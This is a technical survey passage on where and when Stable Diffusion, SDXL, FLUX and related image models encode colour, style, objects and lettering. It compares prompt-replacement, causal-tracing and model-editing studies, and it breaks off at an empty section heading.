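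Word frequency alone does not seem to explain some of these results. If each layer at each moment counts equally, "red" occupied 17.5 per cent of the grid, the smallest share of the four colours, and "standing" occupied 5 per cent. The model drew a cat even though "cat" occupied only 15 per cent and "lizard" occupied 75.

The evidence for layout is weaker than that last number suggests. The cell that contained "standing" also contained "cow", and cows in pictures mostly stand. The early word "cow" could have produced a standing animal, which later became a cat, even without "standing". Another example, in which the model drew a standing cow, has a similar weakness. In a third example, L6–L9 received "on a table" while L3–L5 and L10–L13 received "under a table", and the model drew the ball on the table. It could draw a ball under a table when all the layers received that prompt, but on a table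 is the more usual place for a ball, and Agarwal and colleagues do not show a result with the two prompts swapped. In their attention maps, layout is visible mainly in L6, L8 and L9 during the early steps.

The grid also has no style words in L6–L9 at any stage, so it cannot show whether they would have mattered there. In a replacement test with many more images, Voynov and colleagues found that all the layers contribute something to style.

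### The dispute over fine layers and colour

The two studies seem to contradict each other on colour. Voynov and colleagues attribute it to the fine layers, while Agarwal and colleagues find that the finest layers do nothing. Much of the conflict comes from how they grouped the layers:

| Layers | Grid | Voynov and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L14–L16 | 64 × 64 | fine: colour | no effect |
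| L3, L4, L11–L13 | 32 × 32 | fine: colour | colour, style |
| L5, L10 | 16 × 16 | coarse: object | colour, style |
| L6, L8, L9 | 16 × 16 | coarse: object | object, layout |
| L7 | 8 × 8 | coarse: object | object, layout |

The 32 × 32 layers (L3, L4 and L11 to L13) are the only ones that both studies connect with colour. Voynov and colleagues always switched them together with the 64 × 64 layers, so their data would look much the same if only the 32 × 32 layers affected colour. Agarwal and colleagues grouped them with L5 and L10, but those two layers can't be enough on their own, because the colour still followed the old prompt when Voynov and colleagues gave the new one to L5 through L10. The simplest account that fits both sets of results is that a colour word has most of its effect at the 32 × 32 layers.

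It is less certain whether the 64 × 64 layers contribute anything, because the evidence against them consists of single pictures. Besides the red cat, Agarwal and colleagues show six images made with mixed prompts, but they don't report CLIP scores for these images or how often the same grid gives the same result with different starting noise. In the red cat grid, the 64 × 64 layers received "blue". In another full grid they received "white", and the model drew a blue ball, following the colour given to L3–L5 and L10–L13. In a third example the 64 × 64 layers received no words and the cat was still red, so a colour word at those layers is evidently not always necessary.

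In these pictures, the prompting of seven other layers overrode that of the 64 × 64 layers, but this doesn't show that the 64 × 64 layers have no effect. A colour word there might well tint the image if the rest of the network received a prompt that left colour open, such as "a photo of a cat". The 64 × 64 layers might also affect fine texture, which was not among the four attributes. Voynov and colleagues found relatively high attention to words such as "fuzzy" in the fine layers, which would be compatible with those layers having no effect on colour.

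Agarwal and colleagues tested the finished MATTE method, which learns a separate token for each attribute from the reference picture and confines its colour token to the early stages of L3–L5 and L10–L13. They took one attribute, such as colour, from the reference and another, such as style, from a prompt, then measured how well the results matched both. For colour and style, MATTE's CLIP score was 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the method of Voynov and colleagues. In a survey, 24 people preferred MATTE's pictures to those of two rival methods in 74.6 per cent of their answers.

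This supports the layer assignment only indirectly, because MATTE also trains its tokens with additional objectives to separate colour, style and object. Without these objectives, the similarity between images made with the learned colour token and images made with the true colour words fell from 0.71 to 0.62. No comparison isolates the effect of leaving out the 64 × 64 layers.

Adding one more subset to the replacement test would largely settle the matter. In it, L3 to L13 would receive the new prompt while the five 64 × 64 layers kept the old one. This would require only 512 more images across the 64 prompt pairs. If the colour switched immediately, that would show Agarwal and colleagues were right on this point. LocoGen, a later method, searches more systematically for the smallest set of layers that controls an attribute.

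### One resolution, several roles

Stable Diffusion XL lets us separate the effect of depth from that of resolution. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks, with ten attention layers in each of the six inner blocks and two in each of the five higher-resolution blocks. All six inner blocks work on a 32 × 32 grid, which is fine by the standards of Stable Diffusion 1.4 but the coarsest in this model. If resolution alone determined what a layer does, these six blocks should behave alike.

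In *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*, Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues (2024) gave individual inner blocks a different prompt from the rest of the network, using 400 pairs of prompts. Blocks 2 and 4 most influenced the content, meaning what the picture shows, and block 5 most influenced colour. Blocks 4 and 5 are adjacent on the expanding side of the U-Net and have the same resolution, yet a word can have quite different effects in each, so grid size explains at most part of the difference between blocks.

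The test left out the higher-resolution blocks, so it doesn't show whether they affect colour. It also used colour as a stand-in for style. The evidence that block 5 handles style more broadly comes from an experiment in which Frenkel and colleagues trained LoRAs (small sets of extra weights that adapt a model) to reproduce a single picture. They tried different pairs of blocks, this time including the higher-resolution ones, and compared the results by eye. Blocks 4 and 5 gave the best reproductions, with most of the content in block 4's weights and most of the style in block 5's.

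An object's own colour often ended up in the style weights, so when Frenkel and colleagues used only the content weights to draw the object in a new style, it could lose the colours that made it recognisable. Adding the object's block 5 weights at 40 to 50 per cent strength preserved those colours. This intervention is useful evidence, but trained weights show what a block can be made to contribute, which may be more than it contributes in the original model.

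In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion using a reference picture instead of naming the attribute. They used IP-Adapter, an add-on that encodes the picture with CLIP and supplies it to the cross-attention layers through separate keys and values, and compared the picture's effect at each block. Block 5 on the expanding side, which Frenkel and colleagues also chose, had the strongest effect on colour, material and atmosphere. The last block on the contracting side, block 2 in the same numbering, affected layout.

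Wang and colleagues fed the reference picture into the style block alone, which transferred its style with much less of its content. Previously, objects from the reference, such as flowers or a human figure, could appear in the new image. They could also leave the strength of the reference at 1.0 instead of adjusting it for every picture. Feeding the reference into the layout block as well brought back some of the unwanted content, but also features that a viewer might count as style, such as the round outline of a paper cut.

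Wang and colleagues judged their results by eye, and they name B-LoRA among their inspirations, so their work is not a fully independent confirmation. Still, words and reference pictures are different inputs, and getting similar results from both makes it less likely that block 5 merely responds to the wording of colour prompts.

*UnZipLoRA* (2024) describes the B-LoRA division as too coarse, because B-LoRA failed to recover the ordinary appearance of the subject in a stylised picture. UnZipLoRA adds another block for the subject. For style, it trains all the blocks in the second group on the expanding side. According to the paper's supplement, one block is enough for simple pictures but cannot hold all the information in a finely detailed one. The second group has a higher resolution than block 5, so fine layers can evidently help to reproduce the detail of a style, even if a plain colour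 word has its main effect elsewhere.

### When words stop having an effect

The point in denoising at which the model receives a word can matter as much as the layer that receives it. In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) divided the denoising process of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into ten equal stages (five steps each, with the usual 50 steps) that could each receive a different prompt. Within each stage, all layers received the same prompt.

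Zhang and colleagues removed the prompt "a profile of a furry parrot" for part of the generation process. When they removed it between 10 and 40 per cent of the way through, the model drew a noticeably different parrot with equally detailed feathers. When they removed it for the last 30 per cent, the parrot kept its overall appearance, but its fur was blurred and its beak lost its shine. They also added "yarn" to a prompt for a sphere. Adding it during the first fifth of the process changed the colours and layout of the background but not the sphere, while adding it during the last fifth gave the sphere a woollen surface.

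They summarise the order as layout, then content, then material and style, with the overall colours settled at the start. To check this beyond a few examples, they tested 30 attribute-object combinations, ten each for material, style and layout. They did not include colour in this test, so their claim about it depends on the pictured examples, including one in which the word "blue" had an effect only at certain stages.

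Zhang and colleagues explain the order by spatial frequency, which describes how quickly an image changes from one point to the next. A large patch of background has a low frequency and a strand of fur has a high one. At each denoising step, an estimate of the finished image can be calculated from the network's noise prediction. They applied a Fourier transform, which separates an image into its frequencies, to these estimates and found that the high frequencies increased as denoising went on. The explanation fits the early effect on colour if the colour covers a large area. If it is right, the effect on the colour of thin stripes should come later, but the study did not test this.

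Accounts of timing disagree most about style. Agarwal and colleagues place it in the first 40 per cent of denoising, while Zhang and colleagues place it at the end. A test with painters' names in *ProSpect* helps to explain why. When Zhang and colleagues removed the name for the first half of denoising, the "Monet" picture changed its content but kept its style, while the "Picasso" picture lost its style. When they removed the name between 50 and 80 per cent, the Monet lost its brushstrokes and the Picasso hardly changed. Picasso's style depends largely on shapes, which form early, and Monet's on brushwork, which forms later, so style doesn't appear at a single time if the word covers both.

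*Training-free Color-Style Disentanglement for Constrained Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Agarwal, Karanam and Srinivasan, 2024), a later paper by three of the MATTE researchers, transfers colour during the first fifth of denoising and style during the last fifth. It cites both *ProSpect* and the MATTE study for this timing, although the MATTE study had found that the last fifth had no effect on style.

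Part of the discrepancy comes from the difference in technique. Instead of changing the prompt, this method copies self-attention keys and values from a reference picture into the new one. In one trial, copying them only in the late steps gave a bird the reference's watercolour style and also its light pink colours. So colour can still change late if the new information comes through self-attention. In the MATTE grid, changing the words in the late stages did not affect colour, but that result covers only information that comes through the prompt. The same limit applies to Yi and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly needs the prompt in its last 20 steps.

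### Newer models and larger tests

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) tested timing on a much larger scale, using five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-Alpha and FLUX.1. They started each image with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and at a chosen step switched to one that adds a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then checked whether the person was old. Concept insertion success is the share of images that pass this check, so it is 0.7 if 70 of 100 do.

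The team repeated this for different switching points, using about 800 descriptions and 100 random starting points. They discarded starting points that already produced the concept under the neutral prompt, because these would have counted as successes at every step. For animals, four vision-language models gave closely matching results, and rewording the prompts did not change the general pattern. The same kind of switch can also show when word order takes effect.

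Style, colour, weather, season and time of day became fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories such as glasses usually later. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding an accessory still worked half the time when the switch came 54 per cent of the way through, after about 27 of 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the corresponding point was 47 per cent.

The finding that colour is settled early agrees with both MATTE and *ProSpect*, and it now has support from diffusion transformers as well as U-Nets. However, the vision-language model was only asked about the colour of a table, which is large and often plain. The colour of something small might remain adjustable for longer. The styles tested were broad ones, such as sketch and painting, which alter the whole image, so they could be settled early even though Monet's name affects brushstrokes late.

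The rest of the prompt shifts these times considerably. In Stable Diffusion XL, a new style stopped having any effect about halfway through denoising for a picture of a bowl of fruit, but could still change a kitchen interior later than that. Unusual combinations need an earlier prompt switch, so a horse has to be added to a living room sooner than a cat does. Adding "female" and "sketch" together kept both changes possible for longer than adding either one alone. A time measured for "style" or "object" with one prompt, as in the MATTE grid, may therefore not apply to another.

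The result also depends on whether the experimenter adds a word or removes it. Sammani and colleagues reversed the switch on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, starting with the concept in the prompt and then removing it. Removal generally stopped working considerably earlier than insertion, so for a time the model can still add glasses to a bare face but can't remove glasses it has begun to draw. Zhang and colleagues removed words in some tests and added them in others, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds of test to give the same timing.

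Switching prompts earlier also alters more of the original image. When Sammani and colleagues switched prompts at the point where insertion succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the CLIP similarity between the new image and the original was 0.77, compared with 0.93 at the point where it succeeded 30 per cent of the time. An attribute that becomes fixed early, such as the colour of a table, is therefore hard to change by this method without changing other things in the picture.

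Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, the two rectified-flow models, fixed most concepts earlier and more abruptly than the other three. PixArt-Alpha is also a diffusion transformer but behaved more like the U-Nets, which suggests that the difference comes from rectified-flow training rather than the transformer design. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison matches the models by position in the denoising schedule, and the same position can correspond to different amounts of remaining noise. But using the stages from the MATTE grid on FLUX.1 would risk changing the colour word after the colour was fixed.

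## Causal tracing against prompt replacement

Causal tracing corrupts the words for an attribute and then restores one layer at a time, whereas prompt replacement gives every cross-attention layer an intact prompt. Two overlapping teams led by Samyadeep Basu of the University of Maryland used first causal tracing and then prompt replacement on Stable Diffusion, and reached almost opposite conclusions about the cross-attention layers.

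### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing comes from research on language models, where it had linked factual knowledge to a few neighbouring layers in the middle of the network. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", they ran the model three times:

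1. **Clean run.** The model draws the picture as usual, and the researchers store each layer's activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", the vectors that enter the text encoder, and the picture no longer follows that part of the prompt.
3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one layer's activations with the stored ones at every denoising step.

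In causal tracing, a layer counts as causal for style if restoring its original activations brings the style back. The test covered 70 layers of the U-Net: 16 self-attention layers, 16 cross-attention layers, 16 feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) and 22 ResNet blocks (which contain the convolutions).

The underlying theory is causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into two parts. The indirect effect passes through some intermediate variable, and the direct effect bypasses it. Here the cause is the intact wording and the intermediate variable is the layer. For layer $i$ and caption $c$, the average indirect effect is the mean over captions of

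$$\text{CLIP}(x_i^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c).$$

If the corrupted picture scores 0.20 and the restored one 0.27, the indirect effect is 0.07. The corrupted picture is the same for every layer tested, so the team compared layers by the restored score alone.

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that pictures matching the caption had only slightly higher CLIP scores than pictures that didn't, so the choice of threshold mattered. For each attribute, people looked at restored pictures for ten prompts and marked the layers that had worked. The team kept the layers that had worked for all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP scores and used the lowest average as the threshold.

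They then applied the thresholds to 168 captions for objects, 560 for style, 560 for colour and 56 for actions such as running. They did not focus on counts and viewpoints, which Stable Diffusion often gets wrong even in a clean run. The colour captions paired 80 objects with seven colours, as in "a black bag". CLIP compares the image with the whole caption, so an image of a red bag would still match much of that caption, and the threshold has to separate success from failure by a small difference in score.

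### Causal layers in the U-Net

Causal layers turned up all over the U-Net, most densely in the expanding half, and each attribute had its own set. Basu and colleagues give these examples:

| Restored layer | Grid | Attribute that returned |
|---|---|---|
| First self-attention layer | 64 × 64 | style |
| Feed-forward layer just after L3 | 32 × 32 | colour |
| A ResNet block in the same part of the U-Net | 32 × 32 | object |
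| Cross-attention layer L7 | 8 × 8 | action |

The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for object, action or colour. The team was surprised to find that cross-attention layers were generally not causal. L7 was an exception, but it mattered only for action. Slides from a talk by Basu, in *Interpretable Generative AI*, list the ResNet block as causal for all four attributes, so it is hardly specific to objects.

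The layer in the colour example works on the 32 × 32 grid, which Voynov and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both connected with colour. The example only modestly supports that connection, because the layer is one of several causal layers and doesn't receive the prompt directly.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and the team restored one layer at one token at a time. For all four attributes, this worked only for the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject (the words corrupted with noise). In Basu's example, "photo of a bottle in a room", restoring this layer at "bottle" brought the bottle back, but restoring it at "room" or restoring a later self-attention layer at "bottle" did not. The team found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

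This layer may matter partly because it comes early in the encoder, before the noise has spread far, and every later layer builds on its output. By the time a later layer is restored, the end-of-text and padding tokens have already taken in information from the corrupted word.

### LocoGen

Causal tracing worked less well on other models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated it on Stable Diffusion XL in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* and found that only about 5 per cent of the U-Net's layers were causal. They found no clearly causal layer in DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net model that uses T5 as its text encoder. Neither model had a single decisive layer in its text encoder. They suggest that such a layer exists only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself.

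They therefore switched to a systematic form of prompt replacement called LocoGen, which works as follows:

1. Choose a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers.
2. Give those layers a prompt that lacks the attribute, such as "a painting of a house". All the others receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
3. Do this for many prompts and average the CLIP scores of the pictures against the original prompts.
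4. Move the window along the network and keep the position with the lowest average.
5. If even that average is above a chosen threshold, make the window one layer wider and start again.

With $M$ cross-attention layers, $N$ original prompts $T_i$ and altered pictures $x_{i,j}$ for a window that starts at layer $j$, the chosen position is

$$j^* = \arg\min_{1 \le j \le M-m+1} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIP}(T_i, x_{i,j}).$$

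The team also ran the search on facts, such as who the British monarch is. For these, the window receives the correct name, and the team looks for the closest match to that name.

Testing only adjacent layers greatly reduces the number of tests. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so a two-layer window has 15 possible positions, compared with 120 possible pairs. A three-layer window over the 70 layers in Stable Diffusion XL has 68 positions, compared with 54,740 possible combinations. But a narrow window can't cover two layers on opposite sides of the U-Net, and Agarwal and colleagues had assigned style to such a divided group, L3–L5 and L10–L13.

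LocoGen found these starting layers:

| Model | Style | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | 3 for a cat and for Snoopy |

The style and object windows were each two layers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but three and five layers wide, respectively, in Stable Diffusion XL. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion that its developers trained further on pictures from Midjourney, another image generator, has matching locations. This supports the narrower conclusion that some further training does not move the locations. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training data, but OpenJourney was not trained from scratch. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and its objects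 moved from layer 6 to layer 8.

CLIP scores alone would be weak evidence for these windows, because a picture's match to "a house in the style of Van Gogh" falls whether the style or the house disappears. Five people therefore compared 132 pairs of pictures, one from the unaltered model and one with the chosen window altered. The pairs were divided equally among the four models other than DeepFloyd. The evaluators confirmed the intended change in 92.58 per cent of cases, or 611 of 660 judgements if each person saw every pair. This confirms that the chosen windows have an effect, but not that other windows lack one, because the evaluators saw no pictures from those.

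DeepFloyd did not follow this pattern. Three Van Gogh prompts with different scenes all led to layer 12, but a Monet prompt led to layer 16, so no single layer for "style" would have been right for both painters. The location also varied for facts, with the British monarch at layer 6 and the president of the United States at layer 12.

### Matching the layer numbers

LocoGen's "layer 8" is not necessarily L8. The paper's formulas count from 1, but its lists of layers count from 0. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 the two conventions give:

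| Counting from | Objects (6, two layers) | Style (8, two layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | L7, L8 | L9, L10 |
| 1 | L6, L7 | L8, L9 |

The list for Stable Diffusion 1.5 numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31. If the window numbers refer to positions in that list, the windows would be L4 for objects and L5 for style. This reading is the least likely, because LocoGen moves a window over layers rather than matrices. It is also unlikely because it would put objects outside the group that Voynov and colleagues found sufficient.

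Whether the layers are numbered from 0 or 1, the object window falls within L6–L8, the three layers where changing the prompt had turned a red cube into a red lizard. The agreement is good evidence because Voynov and colleagues introduced an object through these layers, while LocoGen removed one.

The style window is in the coarse layers under both conventions. This is harder to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues' assignment, although their grid had no style words in L6–L9. LocoGen's style prompts also name individual painters, and the shapes and subjects associated with a painter may depend on coarse layers more than the effect of the phrase "oil painting" does.

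In Stable Diffusion XL, layers 45 to 47 belong to inner block 5 and layers 15 to 19 to inner block 2, whether the count starts at 0 or 1. Frenkel et al. and Wang et al. located colour and style in block 5, and Frenkel et al. linked two blocks with content, one of which is block 2. LocoGen thus arrived at the same blocks with a different search, and narrowed block 5 from ten layers to three and block 2 from ten to five.

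LocoGen did not test colour, so it leaves open whether the 64 × 64 layers of Stable Diffusion 1 contribute to it.

### Restoring an attribute and removing it

In Stable Diffusion 1, causal tracing found that cross-attention layers generally don't matter, while LocoGen found that two of them can determine the style. Both findings can be true because the methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to restore an attribute when the rest of the network no longer receives the word for it. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) likewise describes causal tracing as a search for components that are sufficient to alter the output. LocoGen tests whether the attribute survives when the word is removed from the input to a few layers but kept for the rest.

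Causal tracing and prompt replacement can give different answers. Suppose five cross-attention layers contribute to a Van Gogh look with strengths of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the look appears when the total is at least 0.5.

| Experiment | Total strength | Van Gogh look |
|---|---|---|
| All layers receive the words | 1.0 | yes |
| Causal tracing restores one of the strongest layers | 0.3 | no |
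| LocoGen withholds the words from one of the strongest | 0.7 | yes |
| LocoGen withholds the words from both of the strongest | 0.4 | no |

Causal tracing would identify no causal cross-attention layer, and LocoGen would identify a window of two layers. The two teams found this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1, although a real network is not a simple sum.

The experiments differ in two other ways that could contribute to the disagreement. In causal tracing, the remaining 15 cross-attention layers receive vectors corrupted by noise, which may push the picture away from the caption, whereas the altered layers in LocoGen receive a sensible prompt that lacks the attribute. LocoGen also tests only cross-attention layers, so it can find where a word enters the U-Net but would miss a self-attention layer or ResNet block that processes the attribute afterwards.

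The LocoGen paper's abstract describes its measurement as the "direct effect" of the layers on the picture. The term is used more loosely here than in mediation analysis, where measuring a direct effect means holding the intermediate variables fixed. In LocoGen, it means only that the researchers change the text that some layers receive, let all the later layers react, and look at the resulting picture.

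### Does restoration copy a half-formed picture?

There is another reason to doubt that a causal layer stores an attribute. The activations come from the clean run, in which the picture was already taking shape, so copying them at every step may give the corrupted run a continuous description of the clean picture. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and Basu and colleagues did not test it directly.

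The argument is strongest for the first self-attention layer, the one that restored style. In each pass through the U-Net, it comes before L1, the first layer to receive words. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, its activations at the first step are identical in both, and restoring them changes nothing. They can differ only from the second step onwards, because by then the words "Van Gogh" have altered the latent. Whatever this layer restores must therefore come from the emerging picture.

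An additional test by Basu and colleagues supports the same conclusion for objects. They replaced the entire caption with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. When they restored a ResNet block on the 32 × 32 grid, the right object still appeared in their examples. They describe the activations as "signatures" of visual attributes that can bypass the text completely. An equally good description is that the activations already contained a rough version of the object.

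ResNet blocks have another advantage in this kind of test. A ResNet block's output is its input plus a learned correction, so copying the output also copies much of what earlier layers computed. Copying a cross-attention layer's output copies only what that layer adds. This could be one reason ResNet blocks often seemed causal and cross-attention layers did not, and it would have little to do with where the model stores colour or objects.

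The choice of steps also matters when editing lettering in pictures. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) changed the lettering by copying attention activations from a run with a different text. When the copying began at a later step, the rest of the picture changed less and the lettering matched the new text better. The paper attributes this to the early steps establishing the overall structure, which fits the idea that activations from those steps carry more than the intended attribute.

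The other study, *Meltdown* (2026), copied activations at one step at a time in a diffusion transformer that generates three-dimensional shapes from point clouds. It examines a failure in which a small disturbance of the input leaves the shape in disconnected pieces. The researchers tried 512 single repairs, covering two kinds of layer in 32 blocks at eight steps. Only the repair to the cross-attention output of block 4 at the first step reconnected the shape. That layer reads the input, and the latent at the first step is still close to pure noise, so there was no half-formed shape to copy. The model and the failure are too different to settle the case of Stable Diffusion, but the result shows that a search over single steps can trace a failure to one layer at one step.

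However, copying a picture does not fully explain the results. Restoring the first self-attention layer's activations brought back style but not a missing object or colour, and it should have brought back all three if those activations carried the whole picture in usable form. The differences between layers are therefore still informative, but they may show which aspects of an emerging picture each layer carries rather than where the model stores its knowledge of Van Gogh.

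A control experiment could separate these possibilities by taking the stored activations from a clean run with different starting noise. If the airplane took on Van Gogh's style but kept its own composition, the layer would be carrying style separately from composition. If the clean run's composition also appeared, the layer would be carrying that run's picture, including its style.

### Edits as tests of localisation

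Both teams used their findings to edit models, which tests those findings in another way. If an attribute depends on one layer, changing that layer's weights should change the attribute, and making the same change in other layers should not.

DiffQuickFix, the editing method based on causal tracing, changes one matrix in the first self-attention layer of the text encoder. The matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, transforms the result of attention before the layer passes it on. To remove Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues made the encoder treat "Van Gogh" as "painting". With $k_i$ as the matrix's input for the old phrase and $v_i$ as its original output for the new one, they minimised

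$$\sum_i \lVert W_{\text{out}}k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W_{\text{out}} - W'_{\text{out}} \rVert^2,$$

where $W'_{\text{out}}$ is the original matrix and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method resists changing it. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit needs no training:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \Big(\lambda W'_{\text{out}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

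For example, suppose the old weight is 1 and the input is 2, so the output is 2, but the desired output is 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weight is $(1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.8$ and the output is 3.6, close to the target. With $\lambda = 10$, the new weight is $18/14 \approx 1.29$ and the output is only about 2.6, but the outputs for other words that use the same weight change less.

An edit takes less than a second and, according to Basu's slides, affects 0.06 per cent of the parameters. After the team removed the styles of 50 artists at once, the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The team also updated facts, such as who "the President of the United States" was. For that phrase, the match with Donald Trump, who was no longer president at the time, fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the match with Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

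The most useful evidence about localisation comes from comparing layers within the text encoder. The kind of edit that worked in the first self-attention layer left the pictures largely unchanged when applied to any of the other 11. This confirms that the first layer is unusually effective for changing how the model represents a phrase.

After the edit, the model can still draw the style or object when prompted in other words. The prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced a Van Gogh, because it has no words in common with "Van Gogh". After the team replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Parisian scenery. Basu and colleagues accept that the concepts remain in the U-Net. They localised a connection in the text encoder between certain words and a style or object.

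LocoEdit applies a similar calculation to the key and value matrices, as Orgad and colleagues did, but only in the layers that LocoGen identifies. It remaps only the last token of the subject. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues used it to remove styles, change objects and update facts in all four models other than DeepFloyd. Removing styles lowered the CLIP score more in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. According to Basu's slides, LocoEdit also fixed cases where DiffQuickFix failed on Stable Diffusion 2, even though causal tracing had found the same decisive text-encoder layer in that model.

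A successful edit is only weak evidence that the edited layers are the right ones. Orgad and colleagues also succeeded by editing all 16 cross-attention layers, and *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* describes another method that edits all of them to remove or alter concepts. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found that their local edits worked better than edits to every layer, which sometimes gave incorrect results. This favours small edits in general, but testing location would require equally small edits in other windows of layers. Work on language models gives another reason for caution. The subtitle of *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, whose code is listed in Ecosyste.ms' *belief-localization* entry, reports "surprising differences" between where these models store knowledge and where an editor can inject it.

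Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also tried to remove styles by switching off individual neurons, which are single entries in the key and value vectors of the layers that LocoGen had selected. They compared prompts with and without a painter's name and chose the neurons whose values differed most. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 they switched off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons, roughly 4 or 8 per cent, and they show pictures in the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet before and after. If so few neurons carry a painter's name into the U-Net, the location is narrower than a whole layer. However, this method selects neurons by their response to the name, so it may miss neurons that respond to the same style when the prompt doesn't name the painter.

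LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd even at the layers LocoGen had found for the particular prompt. The team attributes this to T5's two-way attention, which leaves essential information about the subject in tokens after the subject's last token. Editing a single vector doesn't change that information. Prompt replacement had worked at the same layers because it replaced the vectors of all the tokens. The failed edit therefore shows that finding the right layers is not enough when several tokens carry the attribute, but it doesn't refute the locations found in DeepFloyd.

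## Layer interventions in diffusion transformers

LocoGen could give a few layers of a U-Net a different prompt because every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors and leaves them unchanged. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, joint-attention blocks change the text vectors and all work at the same resolution, so researchers have had to adapt their methods. The results depend on the attribute. Lettering in an image depends mainly on one block of Stable Diffusion 3, but a test of three models found no blocks specific to colour.

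### What researchers can change in a block

A transformer block adds its results to the vectors it receives and passes on the sum. This arrangement, a residual connection, allows four kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the block | everything the block would have added | text and image vectors from earlier blocks |
| Replace the text vectors entering the block | the words, here and usually in later blocks | image vectors from earlier blocks |
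| Replace only the text keys and values | what other positions take from the words in this block | most of the text passed to the next block |
| Replace the image vectors | the emerging picture at that depth | the words |

For the second and third, the replacement text can't come straight from the text encoder, because block 10 normally receives vectors that the earlier blocks have already altered. So the researcher runs the model on the other prompt, saves the text vectors from block 10 and inserts them at the same place in the original run.

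Replaced text carries over to later blocks. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, numbered 0 to 56, so replacing "red" with "green" at block 5 affects 52 blocks, while the same replacement at block 50 affects only seven. Early blocks can therefore look more important than late ones simply because they come first. Replacing only the keys and values largely avoids this problem.

### Lettering inside the picture

The clearest case of narrow localisation comes from *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, by Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues. They tested two U-Nets and one transformer on pairs of prompts that differed only in a quoted word, such as the text on a sign. They replaced the keys and values in one layer at a time with those for the other word. They then used text-recognition software to read the image and scored how well the recognised letters matched each word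 (an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match).

| Model | Layers that determine the lettering | Share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 55, 56 and 57, out of 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17, out of 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10, out of 24 | 0.23% |

In Stable Diffusion XL, the match to the new word was 0.19 before any change, presumably because different words share letters. It rose to 0.32 when the three layers received the new word and to only 0.34 when all 70 did. Changing all 70 also altered much more of the rest of the picture. When the new prompt described a different scene as well as a different word, giving it to only the three layers changed the word in the picture but not the scene.

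In Stable Diffusion 3, changing block 10 cut the match to the old word from 0.54 to 0.27, but raised the match to the new word only from 0.23 to 0.33. On simple sign prompts, the new word scored 0.68, compared with 0.90 for an adapted version of Hertz and colleagues' editing method, which isn't confined to one block but changed more of the picture. Block 10 evidently matters a great deal for the original word, but other blocks help to write a new one.

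The words on a sign can affect the lettering and a person's expression through different blocks. The team asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a young man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign with an obscene phrase. When they gave the whole model a polite phrase instead, software that rates facial expressions found less anger and more neutral faces. When they gave the polite phrase only to block 10, the faces did not become more neutral.

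Staniszewski and colleagues also ran the control missing from the LocoGen editing experiments. To improve Stable Diffusion XL's lettering, they trained LoRAs on the three localised layers, on other groups of three adjacent layers, or on all the cross-attention layers. The localised layers did clearly better than the other groups of three, some of which made the lettering worse. Training all the layers made the pictures lose variety and stop matching their prompts, even with 200,000 training images. Both the location and the small size of the edit therefore matter.

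### Styles, characters and animals

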